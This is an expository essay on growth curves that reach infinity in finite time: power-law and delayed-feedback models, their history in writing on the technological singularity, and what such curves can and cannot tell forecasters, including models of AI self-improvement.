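# Growth curves that reach infinity in finite time, and whether they make the future unforecastable

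## Growth curves and the two meanings of singularity

A growth curve has a finite-time blow-up if it passes every finite level before a definite date. Mathematicians say that such a curve has a singularity at that date, because its formula has no finite value there. Researchers have fitted curves of this kind to world population, economic output and the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), and some have used the fit to estimate the date of the singularity. In writing about technology, "the singularity" more often means a point in history beyond which people living before it cannot foresee events. Writers sometimes combine the two senses, arguing that because the curve reaches infinity in a certain year, nobody can know what will happen after that year. Judging that inference requires knowing which curves reach infinity at a definite date, how firmly data can establish the date, and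 what else forecasters can use.

### Three curves with the same start

The proportional growth rate of a quantity A is its increase per unit of time divided by its present size, or (1/A)·dA/dt. A town of 1,000 people that gains 20 in a year grows at 2%, and so does a city of a million that gains 20,000. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double, which is about 35 years at a steady 2% a year.

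Exponential growth has a constant proportional rate, so its doubling time never changes. The curve A = e^(0.1t) starts at 1, grows at 10% per unit of time and doubles every 6.9 units, whether it is going from 1 to 2 or from one million to two million. It has no upper limit, but its value is finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the quantity equals a constant divided by a power of the time left until a blow-up date t*. The simplest case is A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), or 10 divided by the time left until t = 10. This curve also starts at 1 and initially grows at 10%. But its proportional growth rate is 0.1 times A, so the rate doubles whenever the quantity does, reaching 20% when A is 2 and 100% when A is 10. The first doubling takes 5 units of time, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on. These times add up to 10, so the curve "reaches infinity in finite time" only in the sense that infinitely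 many doublings fit in before t = 10.

A logistic curve is S-shaped, starting like an exponential and levelling off at a finite ceiling K. For example, A = 100/(1 + 99e^(−0.1t)) has a ceiling of 100. Its proportional growth rate is 9.9% at the start, falls to 5% when A reaches 50, and then approaches zero.

| Time t | Exponential | Hyperbolic (t* = 10) | Logistic (K = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
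| 5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.42 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.65 |

After one unit of time the three curves stand at 1.105, 1.111 and 1.104, a spread of less than 1%, and few historical statistics are good enough to tell them apart. By t = 9 the hyperbola is easy to distinguish from the other two. The exponential and the logistic curve are still within 2% of each other at t = 9.9, so a record that stopped there would provide almost no evidence about the logistic curve's ceiling. At about t = 46 the exponential passes 100, while the logistic curve has reached only 50.

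Growth can also be faster than exponential without having a blow-up date. Growth is super-exponential if its proportional rate keeps rising without bound, and hyperbolic growth is only one kind. Suppose successive doublings took 5 units of time, 5/2, 5/3, 5/4 and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but their sum passes any limit, so the curve is finite at every date. Evidence that growth is speeding up is therefore not by itself evidence for a blow-up date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord reserves the term "singular growth" for growth towards a vertical asymptote, and he thinks modellers have neglected the faster-than-exponential curves that lack one.

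### One word, two meanings

In mathematics, a singularity is a property of a formula. The word's other meaning concerns what people can know, and either kind of singularity can occur without the other.

In the textbook model of a queue at a single counter, with random arrivals and random service times, the average time a customer spends there is the average service time divided by (1 − load), where load is the share of the clerk's capacity that the arrivals use. At 50% load the average visit lasts 2 service times, at 90% it lasts 10 and at 99% it lasts 100, the same numbers as in the hyperbolic column above. At full load the formula diverges, but we can still predict that the line will get longer until customers give up or the shop closes.

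Prediction can also fail when no quantity goes to infinity. In an 1873 essay quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points" at which an imperceptible push decides between very different outcomes. He held that prediction becomes impossible at such points. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside and the spark that kindles a forest.

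Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) identifies nine meanings of the term. One is "infinite progress", in which the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find this plausible. Another is the "prediction horizon", which he says could result from rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence. He also complains that the word has led critics to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because infinite quantities do not occur. Some enthusiasts also exploit the confusion, using the idea of an infinite quantity to make their claims more dramatic.

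### How the word came to technology

Discussions usually start with a sentence from an obituary, *John von Neumann*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann. The sentence contains no growth law or date, and it describes an end to the familiar way of life, which is different from claiming that nobody could foresee what would follow. In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every complex value. The hyperbola's singularity is a different type, called a pole. Ulam doesn't indicate whether he meant the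 technical sense, and "essential" may just mean "fundamental".

The obituary also does not suggest that von Neumann took the approaching singularity as a reason to stop forecasting. Ulam reports that he used his knowledge of ancient history to forecast coming events by "a sort of analytic continuation", the method mathematicians use to extend a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Most of his guesses about the Second World War came true, but he wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately after it.

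The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied a mechanism. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's famous passage does not use the word "singularity". He also does not say there how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each design would take. Without those two numbers, one cannot tell whether the explosion follows an exponential, a hyperbola or something slower. In his abstract, Good writes that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He cannot guess because of the designers' ability, rather than the speed of progress.

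Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put the word and the mechanism together. In a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, which Transpolitica quotes at length, he called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "a kind of singularity" and likened it to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. The comparison merges the two meanings of singularity, which apply to different parts of a black hole. According to general relativity, the curvature of space-time diverges at the centre, while the limit on what outsiders can see is the horizon, some way out, from behind which no signal reaches them.

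Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted both Ulam and Good and described the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded". He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, but for Vinge the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described the growth as "an exponential runaway", and an exponential doesn't reach infinity in finite time, so his claim that the future is unforeseeable did not depend on a diverging curve.

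People still use "singularity" loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity" and called the transition part of "one crazy exponential". An exponential has no singularity in the mathematical sense, because it stays finite at every finite time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), objected to this sort of blending on logical grounds. He distinguished three schools of thought: accelerating change, the "event horizon" (his name for Vinge's thesis) and the intelligence explosion. He argued that their modest versions support one another but their strong versions conflict. Strong believers in accelerating change hold that technology follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when it will cross key thresholds. Those who believe strongly in the event horizon think the future after smarter-than-human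 intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. Anyone who extrapolates a trend to date the end of foresight faces the same tension, because they have to trust a forecasting method completely up to that date and reject all forecasting after it.

### From the curve to an unforeseeable future

Spelled out, the inference from a blow-up curve to a future that nobody can foresee has three steps:

1. Past data fit a blow-up curve.
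2. The curve will hold up to its blow-up date.
3. Nobody can say anything about what follows that date.

To support the claim about fit, the forecaster has to show that a hyperbola passes close to the data points, that an exponential, a logistic curve and a super-exponential curve without a blow-up all do worse, and that the estimate of t* stays roughly the same as new data come in. These checks are easy to skip. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a lighthearted personal blog post, chooses a hyperbola over an exponential for AI data because only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite time. That choice builds a blow-up date into the formula before the fitting starts. A more famous date is 2026, when world population would diverge according to a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues.

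Even an excellent fit to the past does not show that the curve will reach infinity on the predicted date. For that, whatever drives the growth has to keep working the same way at every level, with no ceiling and no stage that takes some minimum time. If t in the hyperbolic example is in years, the quantity doubles in about 18 days at a level of 100, in a little over four hours at 10,000, and in under three minutes at one million. If the quantity is economic output, factories would have to be built at that pace. Assuming that growth continues this way seems by far the weakest of the three steps, and one can reject it without rejecting the fit. Sandberg quotes growth theorists who exclude blow-up models because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He thinks they go too far, since a model may describe present and near-future growth accurately and still stop applying before the date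 arrives.

Suppose the curve did hold all the way to t*. The formula would then have no value for A on that day. This would leave us in total ignorance only if the formula was all anybody knew, and the shopkeeper with the overloaded counter still knows other things. People who find the inference attractive may mean only that something has to change near t* and nobody knows what. That is more reasonable, but it abandons the claim that the curve holds until t*. It also requires some reason to think that the new conditions will be harder to understand than the old ones.

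The philosopher David Thorstad also separates the claim about growth from the claim about its effect on history when he states the position he criticises. According to a *Summary* of his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, one claim is that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate, exponentially or hyperbolically, for a sustained period. It is a further claim, needing its own argument, that this growth will produce "a discontinuity in human history".

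Vinge argues that people cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do. This argument is independent of the one based on the growth curve, so refuting either does not refute the other. Vinge's argument would apply even if smarter minds arrived without any acceleration. In the simplest model that Sandberg discusses, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y = a + bt, from a much lower start. Its proportional growth rate falls throughout and it never reaches infinity in finite time, yet the machines eventually overtake humans. Conversely, world population could follow a hyperbola for centuries in a model with no superhuman minds.

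## Which growth laws reach infinity in finite time

The hyperbola 1/(1 − 0.1t) in the table above follows from a simple rule: at size A, the quantity grows by 0.1A² per unit of time. Doubling the size quadruples the speed. A rule that gives the speed of growth at every size is a growth law, and most models of accelerating growth take theirs from one family,

dA/dt = kA^p,

where k is a positive constant and p is the growth exponent. Curves in this family blow up if p is greater than 1 and otherwise do not.

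In AI research, p could exceed 1 because AI can do the research that improves it. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) starts with human engineers of fixed ability I, who improve AI's level A at the rate kIA, so A grows exponentially. Once AI is the better engineer, A replaces I and the rate becomes kA².

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord derives the exponent p from a model that economists use for research in general. More researchers produce more ideas, but less than proportionally because they duplicate each other's work, so the model raises research labour to a power λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and β measures the strength of this effect. If AI supplies all the labour, A is its computational efficiency, and the stock of computers stays the same,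 then p = 1 + λ − β. The curve therefore reaches infinity in finite time if λ is larger than β, which is an empirical question.

### The blow-up date of a power law

To solve the equation, put everything that depends on A on one side:

A^(−p) dA = k dt.

Then integrate both sides from the start, when t = 0 and A = A0. For any p other than 1, this gives

(A^(1−p) − A0^(1−p)) / (1 − p) = kt,

or, after rearranging,

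A^(1−p) = A0^(1−p) − k(p − 1)t.

If p is below 1, the right-hand side keeps increasing and so does A, but A is finite at every date. An exponent of 0 produces a straight line, and an exponent of 1/2 produces growth with the square of time. The case p = 1 needs a separate integral, which yields the exponential. If p is above 1, the left-hand side is 1 divided by a positive power of A, so it shrinks towards zero as A grows. The right-hand side falls steadily and hits zero at

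t* = A0^(1−p) / (k(p − 1)).

A therefore passes every finite level before t*. With p = 2, k = 0.1 and A0 = 1, the formula gives t* = 10, as in the table. In terms of the time left, t* − t, the solution is the hyperbolic curve A = [k(p − 1)(t* − t)]^(−1/(p−1)).

The formula is easier to use with the proportional growth rate at the start, g = kA0^(p−1). It then becomes

t* = 1 / ((p − 1)g).

A quantity that follows a power law and now grows at 2% a year will reach infinity in 50 years if p is 2, 100 years if p is 1.5 and 500 years if p is 1.1. If p is estimated at 1.1, give or take 0.1, the quantity could reach infinity in 250 years or never. In Kendiukhov's model, AI doubles every 18 months, a rate of about 46% a year, until it matches its engineers. It then follows the squared law and reaches infinity in another 2.16 years.

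Curves with exponents just above 1 look ordinary for a long time. Starting at 1 with a growth rate of 10% and p = 1.1, the first doubling takes 6.7 units of time, against 6.9 for the exponential. At t = 50 the curve has reached 1,024 and the exponential 148, and at t = 100 the curve reaches infinity. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that the singularity occurs at t = n when k and A0 both equal 1. As n increases and the exponent approaches 1, the singularity comes later but "never actually goes away".

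### A test for any growth law

Nothing obliges a growth law to be a power of A. For the general law dA/dt = f(A), with f positive at every size from A0 upwards, one can find out whether the curve blows up by adding up how long the climb takes. At size A, a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). The whole climb from A0 to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), integrated from A0 to infinity.

The curve blows up at that date if the integral is finite, and never blows up otherwise. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, states this test as an if-and-only-if condition for functions f without jumps or infinitely steep points.

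Slow growth over some range of sizes adds only a finite delay, so it can't prevent a blow-up as long as f stays above zero. (If f falls to zero at some size, that size is a ceiling.) Everything depends on how fast f increases at the far end. For blow-up it has to increase faster than A itself, but this is not quite enough, as two laws with logarithms show:

- dA/dt = 0.1·A log A
- dA/dt = 0.1·A(log A)²

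If u is the natural logarithm of A, then du/dt is the proportional growth rate of A, so the first law becomes du/dt = 0.1u and the second becomes du/dt = 0.1u². These are the exponential and hyperbolic laws from the earlier table, applied to log A. Under the first law, log A grows exponentially, so A is a double exponential, meaning an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. Under the second, log A reaches infinity at a finite date, and so does A. The values below are for curves that both start at A = e, about 2.72, where each grows at 10%.

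| Time t | A log A | A(log A)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 9 | 11.7 | 22,026 |
| 9.9 | 14.7 | 2.7 × 10^43 |
| 10 | 15.2 | infinite |

Up to the constant factor, the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which increases extremely slowly but without limit, while the integral of 1/(A(log A)²) from A0 to infinity is 1/log A0, which is finite.

Moravec and Ord both extend the construction. The law A·log A·log log A produces a triple exponential, which doesn't blow up. Multiplying it by log log log A produces a quadruple exponential, and so on. Raising the last factor of any of these laws to a power even slightly above 1 makes the growth blow up, so there is no slowest law that blows up.

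| Growth law f(A) | Shape of the curve | Blow-up? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | straight line | no |
| √A | t² | no |
| A | exponential | no |
| A log A | double exponential | no |
| A(log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | yes |
| A³ | 1/√(t* − t) | yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | yes |

The last row shows that a quantity can reach infinity in finite time and still be small until just before it does. If A starts at 0 and follows dA/dt = e^A, it reaches infinity at t = 1, but when 99.9999% of that time has passed, A is only 13.8.

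### Why Kurzweil preferred A log A

In 2003 the inventor Ray Kurzweil discussed these equations with Vinge and Moravec. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought A log A more plausible than any power of A above 1, partly because it does not reach infinity in finite time. He found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He also believed that double exponential growth was already visible in long-run data. His proposed mechanism was that total progress equals the number of researchers times the contribution of each, which is proportional to the logarithm of the community's size.

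The fact that the world is finite gives no reason to prefer A log A to a law that reaches infinity in finite time. A log A produces double exponential growth, which in the table's example reaches about 10^64 at t = 50, while the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. If A counted machines, this law would also have failed well before then.

Kurzweil's mechanism is a better reason. Ord, who reached the same decomposition before he saw Kurzweil's, thinks A and log A could plausibly come from different sources in this way. But he also calls the range of laws between exponential growth and blow-up narrow, since f could easily fall outside it if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate one another's work. On the mathematics so far, super-exponential growth without a blow-up would be rare, but it becomes much more common once feedback takes time.

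### Feedback loops that take time

In all of the equations above, every gain immediately speeds up the next. Real feedback takes time to travel around a loop. In Ord's example, when a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the noise builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone again. These steps are often too short to hear, and a continuous equation describes the result well enough. In AI research, a turn of the loop, such as building one system with the help of the last, can take months or years. Ord calls the time for one turn the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

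Suppose that each turn takes one unit of time and adds 0.1A², the rate given by the hyperbola's law. Starting from 1, the quantity is 1.8 after 5 turns and 6.1 after 10, when the continuous curve has reached infinity. It is about 16,000 after 15 turns and 26 million after 16. This growth is super-exponential, but the quantity is finite at every date, because only finitely many turns fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. The same would be true if each turn added e^A, which would make the quantity grow as a tower of exponentials with one more level per turn.

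In the same example, the first doubling takes about six turns, but more than ten doublings occur in the sixteenth turn alone. The doubling time approaches zero even though the generation time stays constant.

For a blow-up, the turns themselves have to get shorter. Ord proves that a quantity growing in such steps blows up exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times have a finite sum.
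2. The gains have an infinite sum.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The proof is short. If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many turns happen before any date, so A is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A never exceeds some fixed level. If both conditions hold, infinitely many turns happen before a definite date, and their gains take A past every level.

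Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, as Ord illustrates with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. The times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, so the curve does not blow up. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. The gains still add up to infinity, and the times add up to about 100.6, so the curve blows up at that time.

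These cases also show that we can infer little about a quantity's size from the fact that it blows up. If both quantities start at 1, the first has passed 10^600 after four turns, at about t = 2.1, when the second is about 3. The second overtakes the first only in the final moments before t = 100.6, so for almost the whole period the first process would be much more worrying to live through.

### Shrinking generations, with and without a floor

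Ord's simplest case of a blow-up is a retelling of an idea from Ray Solomonoff, who worked on machine learning from the 1950s onwards. Computing speed has been doubling at regular intervals. Suppose that AI systems running on these computers take over the research behind each doubling. When computers become twice as fast, so do the researchers, and the next doubling takes half the time. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1, the third takes half a year, and

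2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

The generation times add up to 4 years while the total gain grows without limit, so the speed reaches infinity at that point. If the speed starts at 1, then at the end of each generation it is exactly 4/(4 − t), a hyperbola, where t is the time in years.

The original model in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is continuous. It has three quantities: the size c of the computer science community, machines included, with the human community counting as 1; the computing power x that a dollar buys; and the yearly spending R on AI. The community grows at the rate dc/dt = Rx. The logarithm of x grows at the rate 0.1733c, a number that Solomonoff chose so that computing costs halve every four years when c is 1. Combining the two equations gives

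dc/dt = 0.0867(c² − 1) + R.

For large c this behaves like a squared law, so by the integral test it blows up for any positive R. Solomonoff gives the times to blow-up as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. An exact solution makes each about a tenth of a year shorter. Cutting spending by a factor of 100 therefore makes the blow-up take less than 5 times as long. He estimated that R = 0.1 meant spending ten million dollars a year, starting about 40 years after he wrote. He thought infinity was too high, but expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

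Moravec found that the total time can be finite even if speeds don't double with each generation. Ord reports that it is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. If it is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite. The border between these cases lies among functions like n·log n·log log n, as it did for f.

If no turn can take less than a month, the series still begins with 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks. At that point 3.875 years have passed and the speed is 32. The next turn would otherwise take about three weeks, but it takes a month, and so does every later one.

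Growth then depends on the gain per turn. If each turn still doubles the speed, growth is exponential, with 12 doublings a year. The speed is 64 at year 4, when the blow-up would have occurred, and 262,144 at year 5. If each turn adds a fixed amount, say 32, growth is linear, and the speed at year 5 is only 448. If the gain per turn grew faster than in proportion to A, growth would remain super-exponential, as in the example with 0.1A², but there would still be no blow-up.

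Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely, and that the exponential outcome is quite plausible. In that case, growth would start at the pace of human research, accelerate while automation shortened the generation time, and then settle into a much faster exponential until some ceiling slowed it. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even a tenfold speed-up with no change in the shape of the curve would deliver ten years of human-paced progress every year.

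### What a finite record can establish

The integral test uses the values of f all the way to infinity, and Ord's conditions use the lengths of infinitely many turns, but a forecaster has records of only a limited stretch. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after that, and so on. The curve is e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. According to Ord, many readers of the economics-inspired literature would nonetheless diagnose hyperbolic growth.

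Under a power law, the time left before blow-up is t* = 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the current growth rate, so 1/g falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the blow-up date. If the rate rises from 10% to 20% in a month, 1/g falls from 10 to 5. After another month 1/g is zero and the growth rate is infinite, whereas a linear rise in the rate would have taken it to 30%.

Steady growth so far doesn't rule out a later blow-up either. A quantity could start at 1 and grow at a continuous rate of 10% per unit of time until it reaches one million, after which its growth rate increases in proportion to its size. It would grow exponentially for 138 units of time and become infinite ten units later. Conversely, the growth rate could rise in proportion to size until the quantity reaches one million, then stay constant. The record would show a millionfold rise in the growth rate, but the quantity would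 never become infinite.

These examples are contrived, and a forecaster could reasonably object that laws which hold over a wide range usually continue to hold for a while. Ord partly agrees. If a 1% increase in A goes with an increase of more than 1% in dA/dt, he counts that as evidence for a blow-up, and if it goes with less, as evidence against, but he considers the evidence limited. He would also look at whether that percentage is changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. If the percentage is close to 1%, rough measurements will not show whether it is above or below. A forecaster who assumes a power law can estimate p from a finite record and use it to calculate t*, but everything in the forecast about sizes nobody has observed then comes from that assumption.

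Random fluctuations make the law even harder to identify. When Kendiukhov added noise to the squared law in simulations, high volatility made hyperbolic growth look exponential. A run of favourable shocks can also make exponential growth look as though its rate is rising, so Kendiukhov's claim that nobody could mistake an exponential for a hyperbola seems too strong.

### Does the result depend on discrete steps?

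Ord's theorem describes growth in separate jumps, and its result might depend on those jumps. A similar doubt applies to the models in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025), where new things arise from combinations of existing ones. In the simplest version, the number of new items per step increases roughly as 2^M, where M is the number of items so far. The continuous version blows up, like the law e^A above, but the step-by-step version stays finite at every step, even past the blow-up date. Bellina and colleagues conclude that the supposed singularities come from taking the continuous limit of discrete systems.

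The steps in such a model rule out a blow-up in the real process only if they correspond to a delay that the process cannot shorten. If the step length is just the modeller's choice, the model's finite results are no better evidence about the world than the infinity is.

Given such a delay, the jumps are unnecessary. Ord also considers a smooth equation in which the speed of growth depends on the size of A one generation time T ago:

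dA/dt = f(A(t − T)).

With a fixed delay T, A cannot reach infinity in finite time. From time 0 to T, the right-hand side depends only on past values, which are finite, so A stays finite. The values from that period then determine the right-hand side from T to 2T, and the same argument applies to every later period. If the delay can vary, A can reach infinity in finite time, but only if the delay shrinks to zero fast enough.

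There is still a good case for continuous models. They are the standard tool for feedback in physics, engineering and economics, and are accurate as long as little growth happens within one generation. In the example with growth of 0.1A² per unit of time, the continuous curve is at 2 when t = 5. Growth in steps of one time unit gives 1.80, and steps of a tenth of a unit give 1.97. The results differ greatly only near the blow-up date, where few people trust the equation anyway.

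Continuous models can also represent many loops of different lengths running at once. In an economy or a research field, loops start at different times, and some improvements are in use within hours while others take decades. But overlap alone does not bring back the blow-up. If every loop takes at least a month, the speed of growth depends only on events at least a month old, so the argument above still applies with T equal to one month, however smooth the total looks.

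Growth can still reach infinity in finite time if the delays range all the way down to zero. *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) analyses an equation in which the speed of growth is the pth power of a weighted sum over all past values, with exponentially less weight on older ones. For every p above 1, the solution blows up from any positive, bounded history, no matter how slowly the weights fade. It does so even if they fade at 10% a year, when the average delay is ten years and the most recent day carries less than 0.03% of the weight. With p = 2, the solution grows like 1/(t* − t)³ near the blow-up time t*, faster than the 1/(t* − t) of the ordinary squared law. Blow-up depends on the shortest delay, and the average delay is almost no help in predicting it.

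A fixed delay also doesn't rule out blow-up in finite time if growth depends on present values as well as past ones. *Delay-induced blow-up in a planar oscillation model* (2018) presents a two-variable system that never blows up without a delay but can with one. The period-by-period argument shows that this couldn't happen if growth depended only on past values.

For AI, the disagreement is thus about whether the fastest loops can keep raising capability without progress in the slow ones. If they could, Ichida's equation would be a fair picture. Ord lists loops that take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, and loops that take months, such as improving the long first phase of a model's training. The fastest take seconds, such as rewriting the scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and organises its work. Ord doubts that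 these fast loops can continue alone. A model that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might find some improvements, but he thinks it very unlikely that it could keep finding them indefinitely without any change to the model itself.

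## What a blow-up curve predicts before and after its date

A forecaster who knows the growth law exactly still has to measure the quantity's present size, and the measurement will be slightly off. Suppose the quantity follows the squared law dA/dt = 0.1A² and its true starting value is 1, but the forecaster measures 1.01.

| Time t | True value | Forecast | Forecast divided by true value |
|---|---|---|---|
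| 0 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.04 | 1.02 |
| 9 | 10 | 11.1 | 1.11 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 10,100 | 101 |
| 9.95 | 200 | none | – |

The forecast blow-up date is about 9.90 instead of 10, an error of 1%. The forecast level is 11% too high at t = 9 and about 100 times too high at t = 9.9. Shortly afterwards the forecast is undefined, although the true quantity remains finite until t = 10.

### Why the date is easier to forecast than the level

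The true curve passes 1.01 at t = 0.099, and from then on it repeats what the forecast curve did from t = 0. The forecast is therefore the true curve shifted 0.099 time units earlier, so its dates for A passing 2, A passing a million, and the blow-up are all 0.099 units too early.

The effect of this time gap on the level of A depends on A's growth rate. An exponential that starts 1% too high also runs about 0.1 units early, but its growth rate is constant, so its level stays 1% too high. The hyperbola's growth rate keeps rising, so the same time gap produces a growing percentage error. Near the blow-up date, it is therefore much easier to predict when A will pass 1,000 than how large A will be at t = 9.9.

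A plot of 1/A against time shows the same thing. For the squared law,

1/A = 1/A0 − 0.1t,

which is a straight line that reaches zero at the blow-up date. The forecast and the truth are parallel lines about 0.01 apart. Extending a straight line to the axis is simple, and Bellina and colleagues estimate blow-up dates in this way, for example from 1/N, where N is world population. But converting 1/A back into A magnifies small errors when 1/A is close to zero. At t = 9.9 the true line is at 0.01 and the forecast is at 0.0001. Hardly anyone could see the difference on a graph that starts at 1, but it is a factor of about 100 in A. (For other exponents above 1, the straight line comes from plotting A^(1−p).)

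All this assumes that the forecaster knows the growth law. If p is 2.1 instead of 2, the date moves from 10 to 9.1, and for exponents close to 1 a small error can move it by centuries. The data may also be poor. Bellina and colleagues fitted straight lines to the intervals between milestones in the history of the universe, life and civilisation, using two lists from other researchers. One list gave a blow-up date of 2058, give or take 18 years, and the other gave 2016, give or take 3 years, which had already passed when they published in 2025. They attribute the second result to the early end of that list, and call it "almost impossible" to estimate a reliable date.

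Continuing random shocks make the blow-up date harder to forecast than a single error at the start does, because each shock hastens or delays the blow-up. Kendiukhov simulated the squared law with shocks typically as large as the growth in each period. Without shocks, the blow-up came after 25 periods. With them, it came anywhere between 25 and 200 periods, and in some runs it had not come when the simulation ended at 200. The date is therefore still hard to forecast, though easier than the level.

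### How this differs from chaos

Small errors also grow in chaotic systems such as the weather, but there they grow exponentially. Suppose an error becomes ten times as large every 5 units of time. An initial error of 1% takes 10 units to reach 100%, an error of 0.1% takes 15, and an error of 0.01% takes 20. Each tenfold improvement in measurement extends useful forecasts by 5 units, and the error never becomes infinite. It eventually stops growing, because the weather stays within a familiar range and a forecast can't be much worse than a day picked at random from the records.

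A forecast of the hyperbola counts as failed here once the level is wrong by a factor of 2. With an initial error of 1%, the forecast fails at t = 9.80, with 0.1% at 9.98, and with 0.01% at 9.998. Better measurements can bring the failure as close as we like to the blow-up at t = 10, but never past it. For any date before the blow-up, a good enough measurement would produce an accurate forecast.

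In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested that in some fluids with motion on many scales, two almost identical states become as different as two random ones within a finite time (quoted in Drivas, Mailybaev and Raibekas, 2020, *Statistical determinism in non-Lipschitz dynamical systems*). Making the initial difference smaller would not lengthen that time, so better measurements could not remove this unpredictability.

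Drivas and Mailybaev (2018), in *"Life after death" in ordinary differential equations with a non-Lipschitz singularity*, discuss a simple equation with this property. The distance x between two particles in an idealised turbulent flow grows according to

dx/dt = x^(1/3).

If the particles start 0.001 apart, they are 0.557 apart after one unit of time. If they start a thousand times closer together, they are still 0.544 apart after the same time. Under exponential growth, the final distance would also be a thousand times smaller. Measuring the starting positions a thousand times more precisely therefore barely improves the forecast. So a quantity that goes to infinity can be more predictable, up to its blow-up date, than one that is finite at every date.

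### What the formula gives after the date

For the squared law with A0 = 1, the solution ends at t = 10. At t = 11, the formula 1/(1 − 0.1t) gives −10, which means nothing for a population. Other exponents also give meaningless results after their blow-up dates. With p = 3, the formula requires the square root of a negative number. With p = 1.5, it gives positive values that fall over time, although the growth law only allows A to rise.

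For some quantities, the negative values make sense. Suppose a crane raises its arm from the horizontal at a steady 9 degrees a minute. The arm's slope, its rise divided by its run, is 6.3 after 9 minutes and 64 after 9.9 minutes. At 10 minutes the arm is vertical and the slope has no finite value. At 11 minutes the slope is −6.3, because the arm now leans the other way. Once the slope is large, it increases at a rate almost exactly proportional to its square. The operator can still forecast the arm's position, because the angle keeps increasing at 9 degrees a minute as it passes 90 degrees.

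A growth curve may reach infinity only because of the measure chosen, which physicists call a coordinate singularity. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which had singularities at the event horizon and at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that only the first was an artefact of the coordinates. For AI, Ord imagines measuring a system by the average time it works before making a mistake. This time could go to infinity at the blow-up date, t*, while the share of correct answers merely reached 100%. A forecaster using the second measure would see nothing mysterious about that date.

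### Does the end of the solution make forecasting impossible?

Kendiukhov uses the infinity to model a sudden change of regime, and does not believe that the level of AI can become infinite. He wants to predict when the change will come, but claims that near-infinite AI would transform technology and the economy in a phase transition "making further forecasts impossible".

A growth curve that reaches infinity on some date does not show that the future after that date is unforecastable, since other sources of information may remain when the solution ends. The equations for the flow of liquid water don't describe ice, but we can still forecast that a pond will freeze and that people will be able to skate on it. Freezing is a literal phase transition, and physicists can describe the water on both sides of it.

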